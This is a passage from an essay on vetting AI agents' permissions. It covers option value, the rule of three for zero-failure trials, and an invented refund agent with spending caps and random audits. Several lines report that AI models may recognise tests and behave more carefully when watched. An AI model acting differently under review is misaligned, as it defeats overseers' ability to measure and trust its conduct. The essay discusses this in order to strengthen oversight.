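The value of waiting to learn more can still be large. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case about land in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. It assumes that the future benefits of developing the land would average $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn more about the plant was worth $328 million. The owner should develop immediately only if the current benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million.

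Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Botanists can study a wild plant without building on its habitat, but an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. How much development is worthwhile depends on how quickly the first small step provides it.

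Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this distinction to AI. Suppose that a technology brings $1 million in benefits each year, with a 40 percent chance that it also causes $3 million in damage each year. Using it for one year loses $200,000 on average. But if people learn during that year whether it is harmful, and can then stop using it, they have a 60 percent chance of gaining $1 million in the second year. Ignoring interest, the two years together are worth $400,000 on average. If people could not stop, they would lose $400,000 on average. In Gans's model, partial adoption or delay can be better when adoption is irreversible, and the case for delay is also stronger when people can learn about harms in a laboratory.

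An organization can learn a lot about an agent without granting it a permission by running a silent test, reading the vendor's results and talking to other customers, much as Amish churches watch their neighbors. Refusing for now makes sense while these sources still provide useful information, especially if the agent's actions are irreversible. A trial makes more sense when only real use can answer the remaining questions, such as how customers will behave once they know refunds are automatic.

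### Five conditions for vetting

Both arguments assume that a review can reveal something useful and that people can still act on it. In practice, vetting depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Drugs | Telephones | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The admitted thing stays the same | Yes | Landlines largely did, but cell phones gained cameras and internet access | Often not, since models, tools and tasks change |
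| Harm shows in time | Common side effects usually do, but rare ones can take years | Gossip did, but private texting is harder to notice | Wrong payments can, but a data leak may stay hidden |
| Use can be reversed | Doctors can stop a drug but can't always undo its effects | Families could disconnect, but businesses later depended on phones | Permissions are easy to revoke, but many actions are hard to undo |
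| Those affected have a say | Doctors vote, while patients at most advise | Baptized adults vote, but children don't | Staff sometimes do, and customers rarely do |
| Review doesn't change behavior | True of the drug, though doctors may act differently | True of the phone, though its owner may hide it | Uncertain |

Stability is the most obvious problem for agents, because reviewers can judge only what they have examined. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the European Union's AI Act on similar grounds. The law mainly regulates particular models and systems, but an agent's risks often emerge when someone uses it in a new setting or gives it new abilities. An organization can partly solve this by tying its approval to a specific combination of model version, instructions, tools and task.

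Harm has to become visible before people depend on the agent too heavily to give it up. Reviewers can get earlier warnings by looking at small failures, as civil aviation does by tracking incidents in which nobody dies. If software blocks an agent from making too large a payment, the company loses nothing, but somebody should still find out why the agent tried.

To reverse its use of an agent, a company has to undo what the agent did and then work without it. The company can revoke the agent's access in a minute, but it can't return to the old process if nobody remembers how to do the work. It could have a few employees keep doing some of the work by hand, which would cost more but prevent the dependence Collingridge warned about.

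*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a way for communities to govern agents. For this to work, the agent should affect an identifiable group that has the standing to authorize it, its effects should be reversible, and its results should be verifiable. By these criteria, personal assistants are a poor fit because each has only one person in charge, although an assistant with access to an inbox also affects everyone whose messages are in it.

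An organization can address each of these conditions when it writes the permission. It has less control over whether an agent behaves the same way whether or not people are checking, and newer Claude models have more often said they were being tested. The best available response is probably to keep checking a random sample of ordinary work after the trial, without signaling to the agent which cases a person will examine.

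### The rule of three

Even if an agent behaves the same way throughout, a short trial with no mistakes may prove very little. The rule of three, a simple formula, shows how little it proves.

Suppose an agent has the same probability, *p*, of making a mistake each time it does a task. The probability that it does one task correctly is 1 − *p*. If the tasks are independent, the probability that it does *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

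(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tasks without a mistake, the upper limit is therefore about 1 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula for samples of more than 30. Even for a sample of 20, it gives 15 percent, close to the exact answer of 14 percent.

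Eypasch and colleagues wanted to warn surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. They looked at published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with such an injury in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in as many as 120 of every 1,000.

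*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. After ten clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26 percent, so ten trials can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. This limit is the highest failure rate the trials haven't ruled out, not the chance that the next action will fail.

A low failure rate can also add up to many failures. If an agent fails 0.5 percent of the time, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average, and there is a 99.3 percent chance of at least one.

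The rule assumes that the tasks are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that the trial resembles later use and that someone would notice every mistake. Each assumption can easily be wrong for an agent:

- A model update may change the failure rate, so the count of clean cases should normally start again from zero.
- A new mix of tasks may be harder. An agent that did well with returned shirts in February may do badly with broken electronics in December.
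- An agent that recognizes a test may be more careful during it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the broader point that a trial measures the failure rate under review, while the organization needs to know the rate without it.
- One fault can affect many cases at once. If a price list is wrong, 200 refunds based on it are closer to one trial than to 200.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that the rule stops applying once there has been a failure. With exactly one failure, the 95 percent upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. An organization that fixes the fault can't remove the failure from the record and keep the old limit, because the repaired agent is a different agent and needs its own trial.

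Relying on the formula alone can also be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions, and that people should use everything they know. A company that has run nearly the same agent in another country for a year has relevant evidence that the formula leaves out, but it still needs to explain why the two cases are similar enough for that evidence to apply.

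### An invented example: 500 refunds a day

Suppose an online shop has an agent that prepares 500 refunds a day, averaging $30 each. A clerk spends about a minute approving each one. The customer service department asks to let the agent issue refunds without approval. A refund counts as faulty if the amount is wrong, the money goes to the wrong person or the shop didn't owe it.

To rule out a fault rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the shop needs about 3,000 cases without a fault, or six days of refunds. The clerk already looks at every refund, so collecting this evidence takes almost no extra work. But six consecutive days might all fall during one sale. If the agent hasn't changed recently, the shop could instead pick 3,000 cases at random from the past three months and have a second person check them.

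How much a clean record shows depends heavily on how many faults the checker catches. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 14 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. If the shop's clerk caught faulty refunds at that rate, 3,000 cases with no faults found would rule out only fault rates above about 0.7 percent, seven times the intended limit. The shop can estimate the share of faults the clerk catches by adding some refunds it knows are faulty.

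Now suppose the shop worries about a much rarer mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns a $50 refund into $50,000. If this happened once in 100,000 refunds, it would happen about every 200 days. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 300,000 refunds without this mistake, or 600 days, and the vendor would probably replace the model long before then.

A spending cap solves this problem immediately. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the shop doesn't need to know how often the agent would try to issue one for $50,000. The cap has to apply to the total refunded on each order, or the agent could pay several smaller refunds for the same item. The shop also needs a daily limit, since a fault that affects every refund could be expensive even if each payment is small.

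After the agent starts issuing refunds, the shop could check a random 5 percent of them, or 25 a day. If 1 percent of refunds were faulty, the probability of finding no faults in *n* checks would be 0.99^*n*. This falls below 5 percent at 299 checks, so the shop would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault within about 12 days. By then the agent would have issued about 6,000 refunds, around 60 of them faulty. With the cap, those 60 could cost at most $6,000.

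Lower fault rates take longer to find. At 1 in 1,000, the same checks would take about 120 days. If the clerk noticed only half of the faults, finding the 1 percent rate would take about 24 days instead of 12.

### The resulting decision

These figures give the shop good reason to grant the permission with limits, much like giving a drug restricted status. Its written decision could look like this.

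| Term | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may refund returned items to the customer's original payment card. It may not refuse a refund. The decision covers only the current model, instructions and tools. |
| Cap | $100 per order and $20,000 per day, enforced by the payment system. A clerk handles anything above either limit. |
| Owner | Dana Reed, head of customer service |
| Checks | A clerk compares 25 randomly chosen refunds a day with the order and return records. Reed adds two known faulty cases a week to test the checking. |
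| Start and expiry | January 11 to April 9, 2027. The permission ends on that date unless the vetting group renews it. |
| Immediate suspension | A payment to the wrong person, an attempt to get around the cap, or any change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Withdrawal | Two real faults in any 300 checked refunds. Clerks then approve every refund again until the vetting group makes a new decision. |

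The withdrawal trigger allows for some bad luck. If the true fault rate were 1 in 1,000, a given set of 300 checked refunds would have about a 4 percent chance of containing two or more faults. If the rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be about 80 percent. A single fault doesn't end the permission, but Reed should find out what caused it.

The six-day trial can't show what will happen once customers know that no person approves the refunds. Some may claim refunds for items they never returned, which would make later cases harder than those in the trial. This is a good reason for the permission to expire after three months even if the checks find no faults.

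The clerks should also keep handling some ordinary refunds themselves. Otherwise, the shop might have nobody ready to take over when it withdraws the permission.

### Whether a company is enough of a community

One objection to comparing companies with Amish churches and drug committees is that a company is not a community. Its managers can impose a decision on employees and customers who have no vote. Calling this vetting could make an ordinary management decision look more legitimate than it is.

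The objection is right about many companies, but German law shows that a company can share this power. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. An employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The refund system would probably fall under this rule if it recorded how quickly each clerk worked.

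A works council therefore has more power than an advisory group, though it can't block a technology forever. It also represents only the employees, so its members might negotiate good protections for the clerks without asking whether customers are getting the right refunds.

Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto. But as Genus and Stirling point out, he didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected. A shop with a million customers can't hold a vote every time it changes an agent's permissions. It can write protections for customers into the decision, as the invented shop does by letting the agent grant refunds but leaving every refusal to a person. It can also count complaints, although customers are more likely to report being underpaid than overpaid.

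The lack of a vote matters most when people disagree about what counts as harm. A shop can detect a payment to the wrong card without consulting anyone, but it can't tell from payment records whether employees find it intrusive for an agent to read their messages. For permissions like that, an organization that doesn't ask the people affected hasn't properly vetted the agent. A company can enforce its decision more easily than an Amish church can, because it can revoke an agent's login and doesn't need anything like shunning.

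### Whether vetting is too slow when rivals move faster

Vetting takes time, and a manager might object that competitors will turn their agents on without it. In the refund example, though, the time is short. The evidence takes six days to collect, and 25 checks at two minutes each take 50 minutes a day, whereas approving all 500 refunds took more than eight hours. Vetting lets the shop save most of that time without accepting unlimited losses.

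The answer could differ for a permission that saves little, such as booking meeting rooms. A short list of permissions that need no review would be better than reviewing every request the same way.

Fast progress in AI doesn't always favor a quick commitment either. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If a system installed today can't benefit much from better models later, faster progress can make a pilot more attractive and full deployment less so. The pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for an investment firm, Omega Venture Partners. The model leaves out competition, so it is only a partial answer to the manager's objection.

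Competition could strengthen the case for moving quickly if a company would permanently lose customers by waiting. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, waiting has an advantage because the person who waits can still choose either option later. A company that loses its market while it waits no longer has that choice. But a manager who cites competition as a reason to move quickly should be able to say which customers the company would lose during a six-day trial.

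Rivals' behavior is also weak evidence of what is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, gradual adoption is best for society. Companies that don't bear the full cost of the damage won't adopt it at the best rate. For example, a rival whose agent leaks its customers' data may pay only part of the costs. Collingridge also argued that competition can make mistakes harder to correct, because companies focus on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

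Moving quickly is easiest to justify when a permission's mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and undo. An organization can grant that kind of permission after a short trial and learn the rest from use. If the possible loss is large and irreversible, a rival's head start doesn't make it any smaller. The organization may still be able to move quickly by changing the permission, for example by letting the agent prepare large payments while a person sends them.
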